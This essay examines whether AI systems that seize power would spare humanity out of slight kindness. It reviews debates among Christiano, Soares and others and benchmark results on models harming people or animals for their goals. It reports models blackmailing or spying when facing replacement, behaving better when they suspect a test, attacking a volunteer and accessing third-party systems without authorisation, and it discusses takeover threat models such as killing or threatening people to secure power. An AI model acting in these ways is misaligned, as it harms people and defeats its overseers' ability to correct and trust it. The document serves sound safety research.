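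Since 1987, Brazil has also had a policy of leaving uncontacted peoples alone, but some of them live on land with timber, gold and fish. The Javari Valley reserve, home to more uncontacted groups than any other known place, takes up about 1% of the country. Loggers, miners and fishermen keep entering it illegally. In 2022, men involved in illegal fishing murdered Bruno Pereira, a Brazilian expert on these groups, and the journalist Dom Phillips, who was travelling with him. The state does care about these groups, but it has to care enough to stop other people from harming them as well as to restrain itself.

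### Too expensive or out of sight?

One reading of this record is that people spare the weak once doing so takes a small enough share of what they have. The Sentinelese are good evidence for this. Hardly anyone has ever seen them and they have no political allies, yet India, a country of 1.4 billion people, leaves them alone. Their arrows have helped keep outsiders away but could not stop an army. Evidently, a weak group can be out of sight and still be spared when nobody gains much by harming it.

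The other reading is that people go on doing harm even when stopping would be fairly easy, as long as they don't have to look at the victims. If price alone decided, cages for hens should have disappeared long before the slave trade did. Britain gave up well over 1% of its income for the sake of enslaved Africans, while shoppers today hesitate to give up a hundredth of a percent of theirs for hens. Part of the difference is that people care more about humans than about birds. But Britons had also tolerated slavery for generations, and the trade grew more profitable during the decades in which they changed their minds. The change was that organised campaigners kept drawing their attention to it.

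Each reading is right in some cases, depending on how much people must give up. When restraint takes a noticeable share of income, as abolition did, the weak need determined supporters who can win a political fight. When it takes very little, the main obstacle may be that nobody thinks about them. An AI that gave up one ten-billionth of its resources to spare humanity would be like a household with $100,000 giving up a thousandth of a cent. Anyone who thought about it would give up that sum, but few people would think about it, especially if the victims were as easy to overlook as hens in a shed or minds on a server. Humans would probably be harder for an AI to overlook, because they would be living where it began and might be trying to switch it off.

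## Would minds unlike ours care even slightly?

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has studied, and they sometimes give things up for strangers, hens and uncontacted tribes who can't do anything for them in return. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano started from this to argue, roughly as follows, that we should expect AI systems to care slightly too.

1. The one kind of intelligent mind we know has some kindness, and more than a millionth of it by his measure.
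2. Messy preferences with many parts give many chances for one part to be kind.
3. Neither evolution nor training pushes noticeably against a kindness as small as a trillionth.
4. Companies train AI systems on human writing and reward them for considerate behaviour, which makes some kindness more likely still.

Christiano read Yudkowsky and Soares as about 90% sure that an AI would have less than a trillionth of kindness, and perhaps none. That would require them to be confident that AIs will be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only example we have. He thought the objections might lower the chance of slight kindness to a half or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

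### One example of a kind mind

Humans are kind, but one example is little evidence of how common kindness is among other minds. Still, it is a reason not to be sure that kindness is extremely rare, just as someone who draws a single red ball from an urn shouldn't be sure that only one ball in a trillion is red. This reasoning fails if the ball was picked because it was red. Humans might be making that mistake when they single out kindness, which they happen to have, and ask whether other minds have it too.

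Christiano accepts that it would be a mistake to predict that AIs will enjoy art because humans do, since we would have picked that trait only because it is ours. But he argues that any creature that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, whatever its own quirks. Our kindness is not why we ask this question, so he counts humans as a fair sample, though only of one, of whether minds care about others.

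This answers the objection for kindness in general, but less well for human kindness. Soares could see the argument working for a simple drive, such as granting weak creatures' wishes within a budget. He was much more sceptical that other minds would treat the weak in the way people find reasonable, because he suspected that humans settled on one of very many ways of caring.

The sample may also be representative of evolved creatures but not of AIs. A species that builds computers has presumably had to cooperate in large numbers, so kindness could be common among species that build AIs and rare among the AIs they build. Yudkowsky reportedly came to a similar view, expecting something like kindness to be fairly common in evolved life and almost absent from AIs that companies train by current methods.

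Yudkowsky argues that human kindness grew out of a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep explicit accounts of favours and kinship, so they relied partly on warm feelings instead. The people nearby were usually allies. We understand others partly by feeling what they feel. For reasons peculiar to our history, we also had religions and believed in an objective morality. Christiano counted about ten such factors in Yudkowsky's account.

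A long list of causes of human kindness could make kindness in other minds more or less likely, depending on how the causes combine. Suppose each of ten factors independently has an even chance of occurring in some other kind of mind. If kindness requires all ten, only one kind of mind in 1,024 has it, but if any one is enough, all but one in 1,024 do. Christiano thought the factors add up, since each seems to make people a little kinder by itself. In that case, a longer list makes humans less unusual, because most minds would have some of the factors and lack others. About 89% would have between three and seven of the ten.

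The calculation assumes that the factors are independent. They might all come from one source, such as having evolved as a social animal among near equals, and an AI that lacked that source would lack all ten. Christiano answers that other factors could make AIs kind. Being kind to humans is a good strategy in training, the people AIs learn to imitate are often kind, and the people who use AIs expect them to seem kind. He can imagine AIs finding it just as absurd that evolved life might turn out kind.

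He gave similar replies to several other explanations of human kindness:

- It may be a misfiring of our attachment to babies and relatives. Christiano replied that the pressures on an AI to behave well could misfire too.
- A genome has little room to describe a brain, so evolution may have built concern for others crudely. But people can easily tell relatives from strangers, and the powerful from the weak, and they still care a little about all of them. AI training is imprecise in its own ways, and he had seen no persuasive argument that one sort of imprecision produces kindness and the other doesn't.
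- Human societies may have taught people to be kind, through moral norms that AIs won't share. He pointed out that the resulting kindness reaches creatures who never took part in those societies.

None of these replies shows that an AI will be kind. They do make it hard to be almost certain that it won't be.

### Many parts and weak selection

The second step concerns how an AI's preferences are put together. If they consist of *n* independent parts, and each has a probability *p* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

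1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a thousand independent parts, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%. If the parts have equal weight, a single kind part has a thousandth of the total weight, far more than an AI would need to spare humanity. But if all the parts come from the same source and tend to be kind or unkind together, the chance falls towards one in a thousand.

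The result also depends heavily on *p*. A critic could say that *p* is far smaller than one in a thousand because kindness is only one of endless things a mind might want. Christiano replied that if kindness were that rare, it would be very surprising to find more than a millionth of it in humans.

Dai objected that if a messy AI may have a trillionth of kindness, it may also have a trillionth of the wish to watch its enemies suffer, or to exercise power over others for its own sake. Christiano found it quite plausible that an AI would care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. He thought spite was less likely in an AI than in an evolved animal, because an AI gains nothing from it during training. Dai answered that spite could come from training AIs to compete with one another, or from a developer's attempt to teach an AI a sense of justice. The second step is therefore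 a better argument against complete indifference than for kindness.

The third step is to ask whether anything would remove a very small kindness. If kindness made one line of AIs grow a trillionth more slowly than its rivals in each generation, that line would be only a millionth behind after a million generations. Selection this weak could hardly remove kindness or produce it. Christiano concluded that the outcome depends on quirks of the training method, and that nobody can settle it by appealing to natural selection.

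Christiano was impressed by the objection that training might replace an AI's kindness with calculation. Evolution shaped human feelings before our ancestors were intelligent enough to calculate their own advantage. If it had kept shaping them for long enough afterwards, calculation might have replaced kindness. AI training does continue as the system becomes more intelligent. Christiano replied that this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he conceded that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

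A company might reward an AI for getting the lowest possible price out of desperate sellers. An AI with only a trillionth of kindness would bargain almost exactly as hard as one with none, so both would earn almost the same reward. However, training changes the processes that produce behaviour rather than adjusting the weight a formula gives to kindness. If it suppressed the AI's whole habit of considering the other side, the last trillionth might disappear too.

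Selection could also continue after training, as AIs build other AIs. One respondent in a later discussion expected the systems best at seizing resources to multiply, and thought tiny amounts of caring would be especially likely to wear away. Greenblatt replied that an AI with some kindness can still do whatever it takes to keep its power, and be kind once it is secure. He made an exception for an all-out race, in which building shelters for humans before the oceans boil could delay an AI by more than a billionth of kindness would justify.

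### Learning from people

Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing. A model at that stage can imitate people as kind or as cruel as those in books and on the internet, depending on the prompt. Companies then reward it for being helpful and harmless, which makes it behave more kindly on the whole. Rewards for success at other tasks could make it behave less kindly if they teach it to seek power.

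In a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training a language model differs from evolution in an important way. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes for its own sake, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and harmlessness very early, before training starts to shape its motives. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes human concepts more likely to end up in an AI's motives.

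Yudkowsky expects training to miss its target anyway. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had many children, and their descendants invented ice cream and condoms. A company that rewards an AI for treating people well might likewise get an AI that wants something that only accompanied good treatment in training, such as a user's approval. Christiano found this argument insufficient, because similar and weaker pressures made humans kind, and they have stayed somewhat kind in a world quite unlike the one they evolved in. He saw no argument for why human kindness would survive such a change but an AI's would not.

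A related dispute is how much reassurance to take from today's polite chatbots. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, since it could have many different reasons for acting that way. A waiter who is charming to every customer may be kind, or he may want tips, and you could find out which by meeting him on his day off. Carlsmith replies that pessimists often treat an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence while ignoring its good behaviour there, and that they should treat the two alike. He still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems are quite alien, and he thinks relying on such motives in AIs cleverer than we are is extremely dangerous.

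Soares made a partial concession in the 2023 exchange because haphazard training might commonly produce a drive concerning whatever agents already exist. He thought this plausible enough to put the chance that an AI would keep people around and warp them to its taste at one in a thousand or more. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that horses outlived their economic usefulness because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them, provided it liked them more than the puppets it could make from the same atoms.

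### Would the concern survive reflection?

An AI that can rewrite its own mind or design a successor might leave out its concern for people. The usual reason to think it wouldn't is that an agent judges such changes by its current values. For example, if you love your children, you won't take a pill that would make you happy to sell them, even if you would be content afterwards.

The same reasoning applies to very small concerns. Take the AI that can reach ten billion galaxies, loses one by sparing humanity, and gives others a weight of one in a billion. A successor without that concern would take the extra galaxy, but the AI values sparing people at ten galaxies, so by its own standards the change loses nine. If having the concern also takes up resources *m*, because the AI has to keep thinking about people and planning around them, it keeps the concern as long as

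*w* ≥ (*c* + *m*)/*R*.

One respondent thought *m* would be large because the presence of humans would complicate many of the AI's calculations. In this example, *m* would have to exceed nine galaxies before the AI preferred to stop caring.

This argument applies to what an agent regards as its values, but not to what it comes to regard as its mistakes. Habryka, who compared concern for existing minds to an old belief in gods, expects kindness to stop being a clear value when a mind thinks hard enough about it. His example is caring about having one continuous stream of consciousness, which seems clear until you can copy yourself and edit your memories. Then it isn't obvious what you were trying to protect. He thinks kindness could change in thousands or even millions of ways, depending on small differences in where a mind starts. He is very unsure what his own kindness would turn into, and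 he takes this as evidence that the process is chaotic.

Christiano replied that this is really a claim about humans, who would presumably go through the same process if they thought for long enough. He did not believe that they would collectively eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Even if an AI began with kindness of one part in a million and lost 99% of it, it would still have a hundred times the one part in ten billion that sparing humanity takes in the galaxy example. But an AI that decided its concern rested on a confusion might drop all of it, just as people who stop believing in a god rarely go on making even 1% of their sacrifices to it.

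The timing of this reflection also matters, because restraint takes the largest share of an AI's resources at the start, when it delays the expansion into space, and almost none once the AI has spread to other galaxies. An AI that spared Earth at first and did most of its thinking later would therefore need far less concern to keep sparing it. Greenblatt added that many agents will probably make trades or commitments before they finish reflecting, however unwise that is, so a value can have lasting effects even if it doesn't survive. For example, an AI that had promised to leave Earth alone might keep its promise after it stopped caring about the people there.

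### Tests with people at risk

Researchers have begun to measure how present AI systems choose when one option would harm someone else. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in charge of imaginary businesses. A model might be told to raise a farm's yield, then have to choose between an option that meets the target but injures some of the workers and one that keeps them safe but misses the target. The scenarios add pressure by describing the harm as small and hard to trace, threatening to shut the model down if it fails, or mentioning that competitors already take the harmful option.

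The main set had 1,428 scenarios of this kind. In another 1,012, the profitable option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose it. Simhi and colleagues also ran the tests with an added instruction that the model must achieve its goal and that nothing else matters. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them.

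| Model | Avoided harming people | Avoided harming people when told nothing else matters | Gave up the goal to protect objects, or made no clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 9% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 1% | 15% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 76% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 90% | 87% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks the kindest in the first column, but it protected furniture almost as often as people, so much of its restraint may have been a reluctance to choose anything the prompt described as damaging. GPT-4o harmed people more than half the time, but it protected them more often than objects by over 40 percentage points, compared with 9 for Sonnet 4. GPT-4o therefore gave clearer evidence of concern specifically for people, although Sonnet 4 protected nearly everything, which left little room for a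 gap.

The models understood the harm. When Simhi and colleagues asked them which option was worse for people, the models' ratings were close to those of human judges. A model that recognises an injury and still chooses the option that causes it either doesn't care about the injury or cares too little to give up the goal.

The researchers also varied the size of the harm and the benefit. All the models became more careful when the harmful option affected 15% of the people involved rather than 5%. When the benefit of the harmful option rose from 10% to 50%, GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models chose it more often, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 hardly changed. So some models behaved as if they were weighing the benefit against the harm, and others more as if they were following a rule. Even the smaller benefit, 10%, was roughly a billion times the share of its resources that an AI might lose by sparing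 humanity, so a model could fail this test and still care far more than the argument from slight concern requires.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied the weighing itself in one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms, so that the model could save each goal only by doing the harm. They first asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe, until they could place every goal and harm on a scale. Then they compared these scales with how strongly the model favoured harm in each of the 252 pairs. A simple formula fitted fairly well:

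preference for harm ≈ *α* + *β* × importance of the goal − *γ* × severity of the harm,

where *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants. It explained 56% of the variation in pairs that they had left out when fitting it. This resembles the condition for restraint, although nearly half the variation came from something else.

When the model had to follow its choice with an action in the same short exchange, it almost always harmed in 135 of the 252 pairs and almost never in 62. When 94 of the conflicts were set in short stories, the model chose harm in 48% of its answers if it described its next step in a sentence, and in 74% if it had to issue a command to software. Because this measure of concern varies so much with the answer format, it is a shaky basis for predicting what a system would do with a planet.

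### The price of a pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) came closer than any of these tests to making restraint require almost no sacrifice, though with animals in place of people. Nine language models drove simulated tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually took 2 extra units of fuel out of about 200. About a fifth of the detours took no extra fuel. The tractors carried enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could evidently use the controls.

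The instructions listed what the crew would score points for. One version included behaving as a moral agent, without mentioning animals. The other version left morality out.

| Model | Animals driven over when morality counted | Animals driven over when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
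| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra harvested more corn than any other model while sparing nearly every animal, so avoiding them interfered very little with its main aim. Without the line about morality, it drove over every animal it met, including those it could have avoided without losing any corn. It therefore behaved as if its *k* were zero.

The model's reasoning suggests that the concern was absent from its deliberation rather than outweighed. When told that morality counted, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as a living creature and gave up the 2 units to spare it. At the same spot under the other instructions, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". The reminder worked only for models that reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, Haiku ran over 94% of the animals even when told that morality counted.

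The amount of fuel a detour took had some effect. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 17% of the animals when a detour took 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when the detour took the most fuel. But wording could matter more than fuel. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, with no mention of animals, raised the share that Sonnet 5 killed from about 3% to 18%, and Gemini's from about 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the operating instructions made the models answer as machine operators rather than as moral agents.

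Other results suggest that some of the mercy was not concern for animals. Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which belong to somebody. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that their treatment of animals would be scored, both killed fewer than 1%. The models spared animals once morality counted, but they kept taking the neighbour's corn as much as before. Brazilek and colleagues point out that the game paused for a decision about each animal but never about whether to steal.

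Inattention reduced harm in another of Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments. They hid the same conflicts in a simulated office mailbox, where the model had to work out from the messages that a harmful act would save its goal. It chose harm in 45% of runs when the prompt spelled this out, in 25% when it had to work out which act would save the goal, and in 3% when it also had to find the relevant messages. In most runs of that last version, the model neither harmed anyone nor refused to. Harming someone through the mailbox took effort, so a model that missed the conflict did no harm, whereas on the farm harm happened unless the model intervened. An AI's industrial expansion would be more like the farm, because people would die as a side effect unless the AI noticed them and chose to prevent it.

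### From tests to real power

In some tests, harm would serve a model's own ends, so a slight concern for others has more to overcome. Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them send emails and read sensitive information. They then told the models that a newer version would replace them, or gave the company a direction that conflicted with the models' goals. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), reports that models did harm in these tests, which included scenarios about murder, blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic says it has made considerable headway on the blackmail scenarios since then.

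The follow-up used newer models and found that one model could treat the same victims differently from run to run. In a story about a founder closing his company, GPT-5.5 helped him mislead his investors about $35,000 he had paid himself in one run. In another it refused to send the misleading notice, and in a third it sent the notice, then warned the investors against his wishes. Lynch and colleagues caution that they looked for failures, often with scenarios tailored to particular models, so their rates don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

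A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 account of the original experiments, reports that a model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. This is worrying because good results would then overstate how well the model behaves outside tests. In the farm game, Sonnet 5 also killed about half as many animals once the researchers told it that it was in an evaluation, though Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. Tests could also understate how well a model behaves, because a model that thinks it is playing a game may drive over a pig that it would brake for on a real road. Even when a model doesn't mention testing, as in the main cases that Lynch and colleagues describe, it may still have recognised the test.

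There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2025 Anthropic had seen no sign of this behaviour in real deployments. By the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues could cite one well-known case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Models have also affected outsiders during tests. After scanning records of cyber evaluations in which Claude models might have had internet access, Anthropic described four incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems.

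All these systems were also weak. A person could switch them off, and their developers had rewarded them for behaving well under those conditions. The tests can show that a model recognises harm, that it sometimes gives something up to prevent it, and which changes make it stop, but not whether it would still make that sacrifice if it had seized power and nobody could reward or correct it.

In each of these experiments, the model's goals also came from a prompt, and in the farm game a single line of the prompt largely decided whether animals mattered. An AI that ran the world would write its own instructions. If its concern for others still depended on such a line, the AI itself would have to care enough to keep it there.

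Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, because he thinks an AI's safety should depend on its refusing to do certain things, not on its having exactly the right long-term aims. These refusals don't have to work the way a human conscience does. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, but are still reliable enough to use. If a model consistently refuses to harm people in unfamiliar situations, that is some reason to expect it to refuse in new ones. But an image classifier can still be used after a mistake, while an AI powerful enough to kill everyone might do so the first time it fails to refuse.

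## Which circumstances defeat a slight concern?

An AI that would give up ten galaxies to spare humanity can still kill everyone. It may be in too much of a hurry to wait a month, or fear that a rival will overtake it. It may never act on so small a wish. People's deaths may also be useful to it, or be something it wants. Sparing them would then mean giving up that benefit (the *b* in the condition for restraint) as well as the galaxy.

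### Impatience

A month's delay loses one part in 65 billion of the reachable galaxies, and an AI that doesn't mind when it gets them loses nothing else. Suppose instead that the AI discounts the future at 5% a year, so that anything a year away is worth about 5% less to it than the same thing now. A month's restraint then delays everything it wants by a month and lowers the value of its whole future by about 0.4%, which is four million times a loss of one in a billion. With share-based concern, the AI would accept this loss only if it gave others a weight of at least 1 in 250.

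For a small yearly discount rate *r*, a delay of *t* years loses a share of about *rt*, on top of the lost galaxies.

| Discount rate per year | Time after which things are worth half as much | Share of value lost to a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 4 in a thousand |
| 0.1% | 700 years | 8 in a hundred thousand |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 0.0000012% | 58 million years | 1 in a billion |

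A weight of one in a billion is therefore enough to justify a month's delay only if the AI is patient on a scale of tens of millions of years. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason slight concern might not be enough. He has in mind an AI that loses much more than a millionth of its value by waiting a month, which could still be far more patient than any human.

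The loss grows roughly in proportion to the delay. Greenblatt thinks that leaving Earth undamaged, rather than moving people into shelters, would probably delay an AI by less than a year and almost certainly by less than three. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a one-year delay loses about 5% of the value and a three-year delay about 14%.

Impatience also makes Earth more valuable to the AI. If the AI discounts the future at 5% a year, anything that arrives a thousand years from now is worth less than a billionth of a trillionth of what it would be worth today, so distant galaxies have almost no value to it. Nearly everything it wants then has to come from the Solar System, where Earth makes up half the mass of the rocky planets.

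Greenblatt points out that very impatient AIs are less likely to take over. If a takeover took twenty years, an AI that discounted at 5% a year would value success at only 38% of its full value at the start. It would also be more tempted by a deal that benefited it immediately. This is less reassuring about an AI that discounts at 0.1% a year. A twenty-year wait would reduce the value of success by only 2%, yet the AI would lose about 80,000 times as much from a month's restraint as a weight of one in a billion would justify.

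### Rivals in a race

Suppose two equally powerful AIs control Earth's industry, which doubles every month, and they will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their industrial capacity. If one pauses for a month to build shelters and the other doesn't, the one that pauses ends up with half its rival's capacity.

| | The other pauses | The other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **This AI pauses** | 1/2 of everything | 1/3 |
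| **This AI carries on** | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If one of two AIs pauses alone, it loses a third of what it would have had. If both pause, each keeps its half and loses only one part in 65 billion to the delay. Two AIs that each gave people a weight of one in a billion would both prefer to pause together, but without a way to hold each other to it, both would carry on and people would die.

Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he notes that society as a whole gains almost nothing from going a couple of days faster, but one competitor can gain a much larger share by doing so. In the example, an AI that fell two days behind would lose only about 2% of its share. It would lose far more if industry grew faster or if a small lead decided a war. An AI that gave others a weight of one in a billion would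 accept a loss of about a billionth of its share to spare them, and even 2% is twenty million times that.

Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead and end them quickly. If he is right, the winning AI can soon avoid harming people at little loss to itself, provided it wants to and some people are still alive.

The AIs might also agree to pause. An AI with no concern for people would lose almost nothing by joining, so the others could get its consent by offering very little. They would have to check that nobody was secretly building factories, which may be easier for AIs that can inspect one another's code than for states. But the agreement helps people only if some party to it asks for their safety. One of Soares's readers imagined several AIs dividing the universe between them and forgetting to include humanity in the negotiations.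 Another pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly while colonising the rest of the world, and the people they colonised gained little from the rivalry.

Competition could continue for as long as there are new stars to settle. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who spread between star systems by launching small craft. Whoever lands first keeps the system, since nobody can enforce a claim against craft that travel close to the speed of light. Colonies differ in what they value and can act on those values. Eventually, the only colonists at the frontier are descendants of those who did whatever it took to stay there.

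In Hanson's model, the colonists at the very front have nothing to spare. On average, only one of the seeds launched from a system survives to found a new colony. If more survived, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little further, accept heavier losses, and pull ahead. This repeats until the surplus is gone. Colonists who fall behind use what they have to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

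Hanson's conclusion depends on the assumption that colonists do not coordinate, and he leaves property rights and other forms of coordination for later work. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that how our descendants treat their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that settlers who travel directly to distant galaxies go through few generations, so the competition Hanson describes has less time to change them.

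A slight concern might survive at the frontier even without coordination, because it may hardly slow anyone down. If a rule against harming inhabited planets made one line of colonists a trillionth slower, they would be about four light-days behind after a journey of ten billion light years. Stars are usually light years apart, so that gap would rarely decide who arrived first. The colonists could also race at full speed and postpone generosity until afterwards, but this cannot help people on Earth, who live where the race begins.

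### Wishes too small to act on

Greenblatt attributes the neglect of tiny priorities to the time and effort needed to notice and discuss them. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue could spend a billionth of it, $100, on protecting a hedgehog's nest, and its directors might all agree that this was worth doing. But a meeting to discuss the nest would take up more than $100 of their time, and none of them is responsible for looking for hedgehogs.

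Having to work out how to spare people should be a much smaller obstacle for an AI that could gain galaxies. A billionth of its resources would be ten galaxies, and the thinking would use a negligible part of that. An AI that had just taken power from humans would also have thought about them a lot already. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that AIs would be slightly motivated to keep people alive, know this about themselves, and still never do it.

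He seems right about a single mind that plans everything, but the risk is greater if the AI delegates. Suppose it runs its expansion through a million subordinate programs, each with a narrow target such as tonnes of steel or watts of cooling. A concern that the AI doesn't pass on to them will not stop a program from draining a city's drinking-water reservoir. The AI could include a line about people in every program's instructions. A similar line about morality was enough to make several models spare animals in the simulated corn harvest.

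An AI might also have no interest in fast industrial growth, but Greenblatt thinks this would help people only a little. If several AIs shared power, those that wanted fast growth would pursue it unless the others stopped them, and even an AI that didn't want it could kill people as a side effect of something else.

### When killing is useful

While an AI is still fighting for power, it may have a strong reason to kill. If winning would give it ten billion galaxies, and killing most people would raise its chance of winning from 98% to 99%, then sparing them would lose it a hundred million galaxies in expectation. An AI that gives their survival a weight of one in a billion would give up only ten galaxies to spare them. Slight concern therefore prevents this kind of killing only when the killing would barely change the AI's chance of winning.

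Even after losing to an AI, people could remain dangerous to it because they might build a rival superintelligence. Soares argues that taking them apart would be easier than watching them well enough to catch every attempt. One of his readers suggested that the AI could destroy people's technology and leave the people alone, because eight billion people without technology would not produce a rival soon. The same reader admitted that most people depend on global supply chains and might die anyway. If both methods made the AI equally safe, slight concern would give it a reason to choose the less deadly one, and it could feed people after taking away their computers.

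Greenblatt expects fewer deaths from a takeover than many of his readers do, partly because human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. His critics replied that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule. Greenblatt answered that rulers of mineral-rich countries don't need many of their citizens either. A critic said that even those rulers avoid massacres because other countries might stop buying their minerals, whereas an AI taking over the whole world would have no customers.

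A better argument for restraint is that mass killing can backfire. Greenblatt discusses AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which AIs gradually take control of the world. Killing many people early in that story would have provoked a stronger response while the AIs could still lose, and by the end they had no need to kill so many. Sparing people might also help an AI keep human allies for a while. And an AI that gains from killing may not gain much more by killing 90% of people than by killing 30%.

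These arguments apply best to an AI that can safely wait. If many misaligned AIs existed at once, each would have to worry that another might act first, and any one of them could release a pandemic. Failed takeover attempts could kill people too. One commenter feared that an AI might start a nuclear war by forging messages between governments, if enough robots, factories and power plants would survive for it to rebuild. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

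Another commenter pointed out that an AI can most easily leave people alive if it becomes overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight, but Greenblatt and others who expect some survivors tend to consider such a sudden rise unlikely. Christiano similarly thinks that killing most people is more likely to be useful to a weak AI and makes almost no difference to a very strong one. An AI that gains power gradually therefore has to pass through the stage at which killing is more likely to be useful.

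### Threats

An AI might also threaten people to make them surrender, and Christiano expects that weak AIs may carry out such threats during a takeover. Slight concern is worse at preventing threats than at preventing killing. If an AI expects people to give in 99 times out of 100, it expects to kill them only once in 100, so its concern for them weighs only a hundredth as much against making the threat as it would against killing them outright. An AI that would never kill a city's people to get something might still threaten to kill them for it. If the city refused, the AI would have to choose between killing them and losing its credibility.

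Threatening people can be more attractive to an AI when a third party would give a lot to keep them safe, because the AI can demand something in return for not hurting them. Greenblatt mentions threats as one way that AIs with no dislike of humans might harm them, and says the outcome would probably be worse than death.

### Cruelty and punishment

All these agents would leave people alone if harming them stopped being useful, but a spiteful agent might still harm them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering in the future, defines spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) as a preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want as an end in itself.

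Spite can also start wars that a merely greedy agent would avoid. Suppose an agent values an outcome at

*x* − *sy*,

where *x* is what it gets, *y* is what its opponent gets, and *s* measures its spite. It can split 100 planets equally with the opponent or fight over them. A war would destroy 40 planets and leave the other 60 to the winner, and the agent has a 70% chance of winning. Without spite, it expects 42 planets from war and 50 from peace, so it keeps the peace. If *s* is a half, peace is worth 50 − 25 = 25 and war is worth 42 − 9 = 33, so it fights. As *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* explains, a spiteful agent minds less when a war destroys things that both sides want, and gains more from winning because the loser ends up with less.

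Competitive training, which Dai named as a possible source of spite, could produce it by accident. If a company rewards each AI for its score minus its opponent's, taking a point from the opponent is worth as much as gaining one, which amounts to setting *s* at 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests not selecting AIs by relative performance and removing human feedback that might favour spite.

Some people are cruel because they enjoy other people's suffering. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses this trait, sadism, along with three that overlap with it: manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Mild sadism is common. Many people enjoy a political opponent's small misfortunes, though few would enjoy watching torture. Hitler reportedly enjoyed a film of the slow hanging of men who had tried to kill him in 1944, and watched it repeatedly.

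These few people matter because they may be more likely than others to gain power. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that people with these traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because narcissistic and manipulative people badly want power and are good at getting it. Such people also seem readier to make threats. If so, the average volunteer's generosity in a dictator game is a poor guide to how a real ruler will behave. Future technology could also keep a cruel ruler alive and in control indefinitely, with nobody left to restrain them.

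Althaus and Baumann call the links between malevolent leaders and broad dangers such as war and corruption fairly weak. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extreme ideology may explain more than personality does. Some people who came to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, used it much better than malevolent leaders did.

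Ideology can make ordinary people want to hurt others. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three features that Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism shared: certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. It counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. But fanatics didn't necessarily want every death. Many of Mao's victims starved because of his economic policies, and a slight concern for peasants might have saved some of them if he had listened to reports of the famine.

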